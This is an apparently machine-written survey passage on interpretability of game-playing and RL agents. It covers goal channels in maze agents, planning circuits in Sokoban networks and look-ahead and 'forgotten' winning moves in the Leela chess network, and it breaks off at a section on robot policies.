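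Someone who saw only the training mazes could have labeled channel 121 "the cheese is up", but new mazes would have shown that the label was wrong. Changing the channel's values raised the share of mazes in which the mouse found cheese in the bottom-right corner from 40% to 52%. This is evidence that the policy uses the channel, though a channel so near the output may represent little more than the next move. The follow-up's hypothesis is that many such components each add support for a direction, and the mouse moves in the direction with the most total support. If so, the network need not have a single part that determines whether the mouse goes to the cheese or the corner.

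Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, examined a network from the same family, mostly by looking at its activations in single mazes. In the first layer they saw channels for walls, paths and corners. In a later layer some channels picked out the mouse, but none responded only to the cheese. They wondered whether the network ignored the cheese there because training had never required the network to look for it. If a still later layer tracks the cheese, as in the network Mini and colleagues studied, this can't be right, because that layer couldn't recover a position that earlier layers had discarded. Trim and Grayston's own results also count against this explanation. When they grouped the first layer's pixels by their values across all 64 channels, the cheese's pixels were distinct from the rest, so a combination of channels in that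 layer carried information about the cheese.

Their tests of behaviour are more informative. In a maze with no cheese, where moving up led towards the corner, the network still moved up with a probability above 80%. To check whether the corner might be a stage on the way to the cheese, they put the mouse in the corner with a straightforward path to the cheese on its left. The network moved left with a probability below 10%, which counts against a two-stage plan, at least in this one maze.

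### Agents with more than one target

In the game Heist, an agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to unlock the way to a gem. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a University of Cape Town master's thesis, looked for the equivalent of cheese channels in a smaller network trained on this game and found none. The same channels responded to every object, but at different strengths. In a test maze with no locks, the agent went to the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer sent it to the green key 94% of the time.

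Adding the same number everywhere provides no information about green keys or where they are, so an edit can change an agent's target without changing anything that represents the target. The thesis gives a plausible explanation. Activations in this layer rise as the agent collects keys, so the addition imitates a later stage of the game. The edit would then change the network's representation of what the agent has already done. But this doesn't explain why subtracting 5.8 made the agent go to the red key first 52% of the time, or why a small addition in an earlier layer favoured the red key.

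Researchers studied a transformer agent with about 5 million weights that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. They looked for a representation of the agent's goal that they could replace with another. They trained linear probes on its activations to predict what it would gather, craft or be rewarded for next. These probes were accurate, but so were probes on the raw observation, since the agent's surroundings and inventory usually make the next step obvious. Steering the activations along the probes' directions didn't make the agent pursue other goals.

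The researchers had more success with the weights. They retrained copies of the agent with a reward for a single task, such as killing cows or making torches, then copied the weights that had changed most into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough to make the original score as well as the retrained copy. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the agent has goal-specific reflexes, which training can strengthen one by one, rather than a general planner that can be given any goal. Even this interpretation may overstate what the original agent had learned, because the transplanted weights came from training on the new reward. They show how small a change can install a behaviour, but not necessarily that the agent already had the goal.

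### Belief or motivation?

A reader of the first write-up of the maze study asked why it called channel 55 part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese rather than its belief about where the cheese is. One author replied that "motivation" was shorthand for the part of the computation that draws the agent to a place that follows the cheese. Under this definition, changing the believed location counts as changing the motivation. Another author pointed out that channels such as 42 and 88 seem to encourage the pursuit of cheese under slightly different conditions. The reader accepted that motivation must consist of simple operations, but expected that editing beliefs would become an unreliable way to control an agent once it makes complicated plans.

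The experiments fit the reader's description better, because they establish that the policy uses a partly redundant representation of where the cheese is. The 11 channels tracked the cheese throughout the maze, but the mouse often ignored cheese far from the corner, so they show where the cheese is but not whether the mouse will go there. A feature that represents the current goal would have to predict which way the mouse turns in mazes where the three distances are the same. Changing that feature should reverse the mouse's choice without changing the policy's representation of the cheese's position.

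No comparable feature has been found for the corner, and there may not be one. The diversity hypothesis from the CoinRun study would predict its absence, because the corner never moved during training. A policy could then have a strong tendency to go to the corner without any internal feature that people could label "corner".

Saying that the policy wants cheese also implies that the mouse would look for another route if its path were blocked. These mazes can't test that because they have no loops, so there is only one route to the cheese. One could add loops, close a corridor when the mouse is halfway along it, and see whether it turns back and reaches the same cheese another way. The 11 channels may also track anything yellow, since a related agent preferred a yellow gem to a red line. Replacing the cheese with a different yellow object would help test this.

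## Do agents trained without a planner plan ahead inside?

A wrong move in Sokoban often can't be undone. The player can push a box but can't pull it, so a box in a corner stays there, and one at the mouth of a corridor can block off everything behind it. A standard level has four boxes and four targets in an 8×8 area. An agent that solves nearly all such levels seems to look ahead. It could be planning, or it could have learned many good habits during training.

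### Extra thinking time

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the DRC agent. The version with three layers and three rounds of computation per move solved 99% of test levels after a billion training steps. I2A, an agent with a built-in module for simulating future moves, solved 84%.

Some definitions of planning require a model of the environment and an explicit search through it. Guez and colleagues asked how such definitions would apply to a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly, and chose to judge planning by behaviour instead. They expected an agent that plans to cope with new layouts, learn from fairly little data, and do better with more time to compute. To test the last of these, they made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of an episode, so the board stayed the same while the network's memory kept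 changing. The agents then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, while a simpler network with memory didn't improve.

This result suggests planning but doesn't prove it. DRC's filters mostly combine neighbouring squares, so information takes several rounds to cross the board. Extra rounds would therefore help with any calculation that involves distant squares, even one that only applies a rule of thumb such as "don't block a corridor with a box in it".

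### Three conditions for planning

Bush and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. An agent plans, on their definition, if it

1. forms plans,
2. evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and
3. is guided by them when it acts.

The definition doesn't require an explicit world model, but it does require evidence from inside the network.

For the first condition, they looked for two facts about each square. One is the direction from which the player will next step onto it, which the probe described earlier predicts. The other is the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Both can also be "never", which is the right answer for most squares, so a probe that always said "never" would have high accuracy. They therefore used the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

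F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Each probe's score is an average over the five possible answers, so the rare directions count as much as "never". Probes on the third layer scored 0.85 for the player and 0.87 for the boxes, compared with 0.23 and 0.25 for probes on the raw board.

That baseline is weak because it uses only what is on the square itself. When the probes also received the eight surrounding squares, the baseline's scores doubled to 0.46 and 0.52, while the network's scores rose only to 0.90 and 0.94. The gap remains large, and the network's small gain suggests that it stores information about each square mostly at that square's own position. An untrained copy of the network would be a stricter baseline.

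Drawn as arrows on the board, the probe's predictions usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, with occasional gaps and mistakes. The probe reads each square separately, so the probe itself does not make neighbouring arrows join up.

### Do the plans get better?

Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, and decoded the arrows after each round. On average over 1,000 episodes, the arrows became better predictions of what the agent later did. We would expect this from an agent that works out a plan step by step.

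It doesn't show that the agent evaluates plans. Bush and colleagues rely mainly on examples to support that claim. In one, the arrows first lead a box through a corridor where the player can't get behind it to push, then switch a few rounds later to a longer route that works. In others, the arrows lead two boxes to the same target until the arrows for one box change. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the arrows went around it, but when they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the arrows sometimes didn't change. Most of these levels were made by hand to display such patterns, so although the patterns can occur, we can't tell from these examples how often they do.

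A set of corridor levels gives more systematic evidence. In each level, a box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the near target earns an immediate reward but makes the level unsolvable. The agent solved at least half of the levels without extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three steps of thinking to do so when it was 14 squares long. In the examples with the longest corridors, the decoded route extended backward from the far end during these steps, and the arrow for the first box changed once the route reached the entrance.

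### Writing a different plan into the network

To test whether the plan guides the agent, Bush and colleagues steered it with the probe's own directions, one square at a time. They made 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without steering, the agent chose the short route. The researchers added the probe's direction for "never" along the short route and its direction for an arrow at the start of the long route. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random directions of similar size.

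| Layer | Player's path: probe | Player's path: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe's directions worked better than random ones in every case. For the box's route, the advantage was 76 points at the third layer and 25 at the first. For the player's path, the random controls at the third layer had a standard deviation of 38 points across five probes, so some random directions must have redirected the agent far more often than others. Evidently, disturbing every square of the short route, even in a random direction, can be enough to make the agent avoid it.

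Part of the effect has another possible explanation. The direction for "never" might mean "the player can't go here" rather than "the player won't go here", and adding it would then work like drawing a wall. Without this direction, the intervention succeeded less often, and the drop was much larger for the player's path than for the box's route.

Another experiment is harder to explain without a plan. Without thinking time, the agent solved none of 200 other levels with a blocked-corridor trap. Bush and colleagues added a single arrow at the corridor entrance, representing the player stepping into the corridor. Adding it at the second layer often made the agent push the first box out of the way and solve the level. The arrow represents a later move but changed an earlier one, as we would expect if the agent chooses its next move based on where it must go afterwards. An arrow for the box did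 no better than a random direction at the second layer, but worked well at the third. This suggests that the network compares the two kinds of arrow somewhere between those layers.

### When the plans appear in training

During the first 50 million of the network's 250 million training steps, Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of it every million steps. For each copy, they trained new probes and counted how many of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels it solved with five steps of thinking time but failed without it. The probes could read the arrows well from the same copies that gained from the extra time.

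This correlation alone is weak evidence, because almost everything about a network improves early in training. The researchers also made a more specific comparison, measuring how much each copy's arrows improved during the thinking steps. Copies whose arrows improved more also solved more extra levels. This links the gain from thinking time to what happens to the arrows during that time, though the two could still have a common cause.

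### Fifty moves ahead, and walking in circles

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC agent for two billion steps and tested it on difficult standard levels. Their probe for box directions predicted at least 90% of the moves 50 steps before they happened. This result excludes the first five steps of each episode, when the plan is still forming.

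They intervened by raising the score of one direction at a square to a fixed level and setting the scores of the other directions to zero. This made the agent push the box in the chosen direction in 49.3% of cases. In many of the failures, the chosen push would have trapped the box. The success rate was 82.5% when they counted a case as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked.

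The probe for the player's direction gave a very different result. Its F1 score was 72.3%, but changing its output altered the player's move in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% when any alternative counted. Interventions on the same kind of feature almost always succeeded in Bush and colleagues' levels. However, Bush and colleagues marked a whole route at every step, in levels where both routes led to a solution, while Taufeeque and colleagues changed one square in a level where most alternatives are bad. The player's path also depends largely on where the boxes have to go. An intervention's success rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the situations in which it was measured.

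When the researchers wrote a poor plan into the network and then stopped intervening, the agent usually worked out a better plan and followed it. This is some evidence that the network does more than replay a stored route.

They also found that the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step costs 0.1 points. They call this "pacing" and argue that training encourages it because it gives the network time to plan. On medium-difficulty levels they recorded 13,702 such circles, most of which began in the first five steps. The evidence comes from several tests:

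- Six forced thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles.
- When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of steps standing still, the agent then followed its original course for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.
- The decoded plan was worse than usual at the start of a circle and improved about 60% faster than at comparable moments.
- In agents trained with a cheaper option to stand still, standing still replaced much of the walking, while the total time spent on both stayed about the same.

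This makes it likely that the agent gains from the extra time, but it doesn't show that the agent paces in order to get it. A probe for whether the agent was in a circle scored only 31%, against 13% for always answering yes. An agent without a settled plan might wander, and if wandering helps, training would be unlikely to remove the habit.

### Reading the plan from single channels

Probes and interventions show where the plan is, but not how the network makes it. To find out how, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied the weights of the same kind of agent. They inspected all 96 channels and found that 59, which they call path channels, store the plan directly. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value at a square means that a box there will go right. Twenty-nine of the path channels mix several directions.

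To test these labels, they erased what a group of channels had stored from the previous round and let the network recompute it from the current board. Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels.

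Changing the box channels by hand redirected the agent in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than the 82.5% with the earlier probe. Changing the player's channels redirected it in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% with the probe. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes had also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. Another group of channels reached 99.7%, but these hold the next move just before the output, so their high score is little evidence of planning.

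Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover the steps after that. This division matters when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. The long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over, and then the second push moves to a short-term channel.

### How the weights build a route

Some of DRC's kernels, the small filters that compute its channels, extend the plan by copying a path channel's value to the next square along the route. In a simplified example, a box is at row 1, column 1, its target is at row 3, column 3, and there are no walls between them. The box can go down and then right, or right and then down.

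1. Kernels that read the board raise "down" and "right" at the box, (1,1). They also raise "down" just above the target, at (2,3), and "right" just to the left of it, at (3,2).
2. Forward kernels extend the plan from the box, copying "down" to (2,1) and "right" to (1,2). Backward kernels extend it from the target, copying "down" to (1,3) and "right" to (3,1).
3. Turn kernels connect "down" at (2,1) with "right" at (3,1), and "right" at (1,2) with "down" at (1,3). There are now two complete routes.
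4. Negative contributions at the target and at the box stop the routes from growing past them.
5. At (1,1), "down" and "right" suppress each other. "Down" reinforces itself slightly more, so it wins, and the other route fades.
6. A channel for the player copies the box's "down" to the square above the box, where the player has to stand to push it. Other channels pick out the value at the player's own square, which becomes the next move.

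In the real example this is based on, the agent chose between the routes during its second step. When the researchers removed the kernels through which the two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active. Bush and colleagues had already suggested, from watching the arrows, that the agent searches from both ends at once, and the kernels show how it does so.

The same kernels can undo a dead end. Leaving out the network's other operations, the update for "right" along a row is roughly

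r′(x) = r(x) + a·r(x − 1) + b·r(x + 1)

where a is the strength of the forward kernel and b that of the backward kernel. Suppose that both are 0.5, the squares on a route have the value 1, and the wall at its end has −4. The square before the wall then gets 1 + 0.5 − 2 = −0.5, and in the next round it pulls down the square before it. Step by step, the negative value travels back along the route.

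In one 20×20 level, a planned route that started from the target passed a junction and ended at a wall. Negative values spread back from there until the other branch at the junction could grow, and that branch led to the box. When the researchers made the values at the wall positive, the plan went straight through the wall. They repeated this test in 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan was collapsing next to a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the collapse in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones, where negative values also have other functions.

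### What the weights add

Understanding how an agent's weights work can explain failures that a probe would only describe. DRC trained on 10×10 boards, including the outer walls. With a new output stage that accepts larger boards, it solved simple zigzag levels up to 15×15 squares but failed on larger ones. The path values faded with distance, so the two ends of the plan never met. Multiplying the weights that carry the memory forward by a factor of 1.2 let the agent solve zigzags up to 25×25. This result supports the explanation, but not every detail of it, because strengthening only the kernels of the path channels worked less well than strengthening all of these weights.

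The agent usually takes the shortest route, but it seems to select the route that connects first and most strongly rather than compare lengths. That route is normally the shortest because plans grow a little in each round. Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partial routes in its memory, with total lengths of 13 and 7 squares. When both were two squares short of the target, the agent took the longer one. When the longer route had three squares to go and the shorter one two, it took the shorter.

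This bears on Bush and colleagues' second condition, that the agent evaluates its plans. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that DRC doesn't search, which they defined as generating several plans, predicting how good each would be and choosing the best. They had found neither competing plans side by side nor a value for each plan. The later work did find competing routes and a mechanism that chooses between them. It also argues that the path values resemble estimates of future reward, because positive values spread from targets and negative ones from obstacles. But these values don't include the penalty for each step, and the length of a route affects the choice only through timing. The network clearly rejects routes that hit a wall, but there is little evidence that it scores the outcome of a whole plan. Whether rejecting those routes counts as evaluation depends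 on how much prediction evaluation requires.

Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't label 21 of the 96 channels. They also don't know how the agent decides to switch from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle or the player by one square sometimes changes the plan. In one level, the agent tried indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target. Bush and colleagues had interpreted their examples of diverted boxes as a sign that the network represents the rule that a target can hold only one box, but this failure shows that any such representation is unreliable.

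### Other agents and other games

The main findings also held in other networks. Four more DRC agents, trained from different random starting weights, developed path channels, kernels that extend plans, and suppression between directions, although the suppression was less clear in some. The plan in a smaller DRC, with one layer and one round per move, predicted less far ahead but still improved with time. About 60% of this agent's early circles disappeared when it had more time to compute.

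Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 study included a ResNet, which has no memory and computes everything afresh at each move. Surprisingly, a probe could still predict its box moves 50 steps ahead with about 80% accuracy. The plan became clearer from layer to layer but not from one move to the next. So memory isn't necessary for encoding a long plan, though an agent does need it to benefit from standing still. The researchers did not establish how the ResNet makes its plan, and there is no reason to assume it uses the same kernels.

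Evidence from other environments is limited. Bush and colleagues report preliminary probing results for a simplified Pac-Man, and they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Sokoban is an unusually favourable case because nothing moves by chance, the agent sees the whole board, and the boxes and targets are obvious places to start a plan. DRC's layers also keep the shape of the board, so the activations can represent a route at the matching positions. Researchers have found signs of look-ahead in a chess network too, but a chess player also has to allow for an opponent's possible replies, which a single path can't represent.

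## Does an algorithm found inside a game-playing network decide its moves?

Researchers looked for human ideas in chess networks before they looked for algorithms. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, so it had no human games to copy ideas from. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) used linear probes to test whether the network had still learned some of these ideas.

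### Human concepts in AlphaZero

Some of their concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program that scores a position on things like king safety and threats. They wrote 116 more, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. They trained a probe for each concept on every layer, and repeated this for copies of the network saved during a million training steps. As controls, they trained probes to predict the concepts from the raw board, and others to predict random numbers instead of the concepts.

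Early in training, the probes could hardly predict Stockfish's overall score. From 64,000 steps on, they explained more than 75% of its variance after ten layers. The probe for whether the opponent threatens checkmate became more accurate from layer to layer, which McGrath and colleagues took as a sign that the network looks at least one move ahead.

They acknowledged that a probe may detect something that only correlates with the concept, and one of their results looks like an example. They examined the positions where the predicted Stockfish score was furthest from the real one. In all 12 where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish handles such captures in its search, so its score for the position doesn't include them. The probe had evidently found something close to Stockfish's score that also included the chance to win the queen.

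Changing a concept to see whether the network uses it is hard in chess, because the concepts depend on each other. If a queen shields its king from attack, moving the queen to safety puts the king in check, so whether the queen can be captured can't be changed on its own. Changing the network's activations instead risks pushing them outside their normal range. McGrath and colleagues therefore describe their results as correlations.

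### Probes and behaviour in Hex

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, used probes and tests of behaviour to study an agent trained by AlphaZero's method to play Hex. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Players learn to recognise patterns such as the bridge, where either of two empty cells would connect a pair of pieces. If the opponent takes one, the player takes the other.

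For each of nine patterns, the researchers generated 2,500 boards and trained probes to detect the pattern. For the control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same fixed way, which keeps all the information but destroys the patterns that matter in Hex. The probes did much better on the real boards.

For each pattern, they then built 100 boards on which the agent would win only if it correctly answered an attack on the pattern. By the end of training, the agent could use all the patterns that help their owner. The full agent, which includes a tree search, began to pass these tests earlier in training than the network alone did. This suggests that the search found the right replies first and the network learned them from it.

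The two kinds of test show that the agent encodes the patterns and plays them well, but they don't link the encoding to the play. Lovering and colleagues did not check whether the agent went wrong on the same boards where the network failed to encode the pattern. They also acknowledge that an agent could pass all the tests for helpful patterns just by blocking any chain that is about to win.

### Teaching grandmasters new concepts

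Probes need labels, so they can't find a concept that people don't have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for such concepts in AlphaZero. They represented each concept as a direction v in a layer and searched for the v with the smallest

|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|

that still met a set of conditions defining the concept. This favours directions that involve few units. For concepts that motivate a plan, the conditions came from sequences of positions, and the method drew on AlphaZero's search as well as its network.

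The researchers kept a concept only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and if it was teachable, meaning that another AI system without the concept could learn it and do better on a related task. They then used these concepts to select chess positions for four of the world's top grandmasters. In one position, most players would capture a pawn or piece with the rook on the king's side, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. After studying AlphaZero's moves in such positions, all four grandmasters were better at finding the moves it would choose.

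This tests whether people can learn something useful from the examples, not whether AlphaZero uses the direction v to choose its moves. Even if no later layer depended on v, it could still be a good way to select instructive positions. The grandmasters may also have become familiar with AlphaZero's style in general. One could check this by giving other players the same amount of practice on AlphaZero's moves in positions unrelated to the concept.

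### Looking ahead in Leela

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, intervened on activations to look for part of an algorithm. They tested whether Leela's network, without its tree search, looks ahead to future moves before choosing the next one. Because the network has separate activations for each square, they could look for a future move at the square where the piece would land.

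The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess, each with a single winning line, and filtered them using Leela and a much smaller network. They discarded a puzzle if the small network gave any of the player's winning moves a probability above 10%, since a simple rule of thumb might be enough to find that move. Of the rest, they kept only those where Leela gave each of the player's winning moves at least 50% and the small network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, which makes the line predictable. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

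In one position, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If each player's turn counts as one move, the first move lands on g6 and the third on h4. If Leela looks ahead, its activations at h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move.

To test this, the researchers patched in activations, one square at a time, from a slightly altered position. They tried many small alterations, such as adding a pawn, and chose one that stopped Leela from choosing the winning move but hardly affected the small network. They measured the result in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the winning move.

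The altered square mattered most in early layers, and the target square of the first move mattered most in late layers. In between, the target square of the third move became important. At layer 10, patching it lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

### From the third move to the first

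Information about the third move has to reach the first move's target square to affect the decision. In a transformer, attention heads copy information between tokens. Each head has a weight for every pair of squares, or 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights. When Jenner and colleagues patched the heads one by one, a head in layer 12, called L12H12, stood out. It often gave a high weight to the connection from the third move's target square to the first move's.

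Setting that one weight to zero lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. Removing the connection had less effect in most of the remaining puzzles, so the network can't depend on it alone to choose its move.

Other heads connect squares according to how a piece moves, such as squares a knight's move apart. The researchers blocked information from leaving the third move's target square through the heads that matched the piece landing there. This lowered the log odds by 1.5 or more in at least 60% of the puzzles whose lines continued past the third move. Blocking it in heads for other pieces had little effect. The network therefore seems to use these heads to compute what the piece could do from its new square.

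Finally, they trained a probe to name the target of the third move. Given the target t of the first move, it scored every square y with

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t) + c

where h is the list of activations at a square and the probe learns U, V and c. It was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

These results are strongest for sacrifices. In 83% of the filtered puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece, compared with 47% before filtering. When the squares differed, nearly all the effects were smaller, and the single weight in L12H12 mattered less than the other 4,095 combined.

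### Longer lines and alternatives

Jenner and colleagues had studied only one line of play at a time. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to longer lines and to positions with two good moves. The probes were less accurate for later moves, but even for the seventh move, which is the player's fourth, they were somewhat more accurate than on an untrained network.

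The mechanism varied with the type of puzzle. Attention head L12H12 mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, especially if checkmate followed. Another head in the same layer responded more to lines without checkmate. For some patterns of moves, no single head had a strong effect when patched.

To study how Leela handles alternative moves, Cruz collected 609 puzzles in which it gave each of two first moves a probability of about one half. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other line. We would expect this if the network compares what the two moves lead to. Cruz still couldn't determine whether the network plans or matches elaborate patterns. Even a memorised pattern such as "sacrifice here, then mate there" could have its parts stored at the squares involved.

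### Winning moves that the network drops

Jenner and colleagues' main dataset contained only puzzles that Leela solved. This was sensible, because they needed to know which line to look for, but it meant that the look-ahead they found always agreed with the move. Sandmann and colleagues studied positions where the look-ahead and the move disagree.

They decoded a move from every layer and looked for puzzles in which the winning move ranked first at some middle layer but not at the output. With nearly the same filters as before, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. To rule out lines that Leela couldn't play at all, they required it to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves after the earlier moves had been played.

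In one forgotten puzzle, capturing on f1 with the queen leads to checkmate on the next turn. The decoded probability of this capture was 88% at layer 12, 31% at layer 13 and 6% at the output, where the network ranked a quiet queen move first. Across all forgotten puzzles, the winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% and ended in checkmate in nearly half. In 68.3%, the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one.

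The winning move's ranking first in a middle layer is weak evidence that the network computed the solution. The queen capture was already the top move after the first layer, at 46%, long before the look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found. Early layers tend to favour captures, and 77.9% of the winning moves were captures, so some may have ranked first for that reason alone.

### Look-ahead still works

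Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's target square again had an unusually large effect in the middle layers. In 85.9% of the puzzles they could test this way, the effect was larger than 95% of the effects of patching random squares. A probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

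The test most relevant to the objection about captures used 2,068 puzzles that showed this sign of look-ahead and in which the winning move still ranked first just before the last layer. Cutting the connection in L12H12 between the third and first moves removed the winning move from first place in 29.9% of them, and also cutting the matching connection in a head one layer later raised the figure to 44.4%. Cutting L12H12's other 4,095 connections instead removed the winning move from first place in 9.8%. In the 44.4%, the winning move ranked first because of look-ahead. The true share may be higher, since the information can take other routes, but the test doesn't establish that look-ahead produced the middle-layer solution in all 8,648 puzzles.

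The network also has a value head, an output that estimates the chances of a win, draw or loss. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, it gave a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the network's chosen move. These estimates come from running the network again on each of the two resulting positions, so they don't show that the network had identified the correct move before playing another. In the original position, the value head gave an average chance of 21.6% for a win, 42.1% for a draw and 36.3% for a loss. After the correct move, the chance of a win was 75.6%. The value head's output therefore usually indicated the win one move later, but not when the network selected its move.

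### Steering against caution

In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the winning move still ranked first after the last layer's attention step, so it must have lost first place in the feed-forward step that follows. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play, because quiet moves so often replaced sacrifices.

They measured this preference with Stockfish's scores. If c is a score, such as the player's king safety, and move m changes it by Δc(m), then a layer's preference for c is

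Σₘ π(m) Δc(m)

where π(m) is the probability that the layer gives to the move. On 10,000 positions from games between chess programs, the early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats. The late layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

To test whether this shift causes the forgetting, the researchers calculated the direction in the activations that would most increase the final policy's preference for each score, averaged over many positions. They pushed the activations along that direction or against it. The best setting, a push at layer 13 (just before the last layer) half as large as the average activation, made the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats.

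The push recovered 71.7% of the separate set of forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the solve rate from 88.6% to 92.4% when the researchers chose its strength on one half and measured the result on the other. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously missed, but no longer solved 129 others. Pushes of equal size in random directions did much worse.

The steering result supports the explanation, but less directly than a reader might infer from the 71.7%. On the general set, steering recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles and solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. These percentages imply that about 280 of the 519 new solutions were to forgotten puzzles and about 240 were not. So steering did more than release solutions that the network had already found. Puzzles often reward bold moves, so steering towards bold play would help even if nothing had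 suppressed the answer.

Sandmann and colleagues tested a version of this objection. Scores that distinguished captures, checks and sacrifices from other moves tended to make better steering directions, with a correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. But three of the four safety-related scores worked clearly better than expected from this correlation. When the researchers steered at layer 2, about three quarters of the gain in log odds in the recovered puzzles appeared only in the last layer, as we would expect if steering weakened something that the last layer does.

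The direction was also calculated from the final policy's preferences, so it was bound to change how cautiously the network played. It is therefore a good test of whether caution causes the network to fail these puzzles, but it doesn't identify a "safety" feature that the network itself computes.

### Did training ask for these mistakes?

Leela's network learns to match how often a tree search visits each move. If the search visited quiet moves most often in these positions, a network that favoured them would simply be matching its training data. The researchers checked this by running the search on every puzzle with the settings that had produced the original training data. On forgotten puzzles, the correct move received 93.1% of visits on average and was the most visited move in 99.4% of cases. Training on these positions would therefore have favoured the correct move.

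The last layer's output was further from this target than the previous layer's in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, but in only 7.3% of solved ones. Removing the last layer would be a bad fix, because the complete network plays about 600 Elo points better than the version that stops one layer earlier. Cautious play probably helps in most of the games Leela trained on, and the network also plays cautiously in rare positions where doing so is wrong.

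The full engine usually corrects the mistake through search, which a policy used on its own lacks. The engine found the winning move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles when its search was limited to eight positions, and in 99.1% when the limit was 2,048.

### Contributing to a move without deciding it

Suppose that look-ahead adds 3 to the score of a sacrifice, other parts of the network subtract 2, and a quiet move scores 2. The sacrifice scores 1 in total and has a probability of 27%, so the network plays the quiet move. Removing the look-ahead contribution lowers the sacrifice's score to −2 and its probability to 2%. This is a large effect in the expected direction, but the network still plays the quiet move.

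The same thing happened in the puzzle with the queen capture. Cutting one connection in L12H12 lowered the capture's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, but the network wasn't going to play it anyway. The policy used look-ahead here but didn't choose its move because of it. An internal feature can therefore be real, causally active and correct about the position while something else determines the action.

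To explain individual moves, researchers also need to know how often the policy plays the algorithm's answer, including when the policy makes a mistake. The forgotten puzzles don't give a general rate, because the filters selected unusually hard positions with one winning line. Among those positions, though, there was more than one forgotten puzzle for every three solved ones.

It also isn't clear how widely the caution explanation applies. Forgotten puzzles appeared in several other Leela networks of different sizes, but the researchers traced the cause in only one network. Their measure of caution relies on Stockfish's scores and covers only the position immediately after a move. They also haven't worked out how the last layer produces the preference for safe play, whereas researchers have worked out how some of the kernels in the Sokoban agent extend plans.

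## Do internal features explain why a robot fails?

Suppose a robot has to put a bowl on a plate, and its gripper closes two centimetres short of the bowl. The policy may have computed the bowl's position wrongly, or it may have had the right position and closed the gripper too early. Both mistakes can produce the same movement, so a video doesn't show which one occurred.

Ahmed and colleagues try to distinguish closing the gripper too early from misjudging the distance, using two features from their invented example, "gripper near the bowl" and "gripper closing next". In that example, "gripper closing next" was on while "gripper near the bowl" was off, a sign of closing too early. If "gripper near the bowl" is on while the gripper is still short of the bowl, the policy has probably misjudged the distance. This reasoning works only if the features' names are accurate in failed attempts as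 well as successful ones, and if the policy uses the features.

### From images and words to movement

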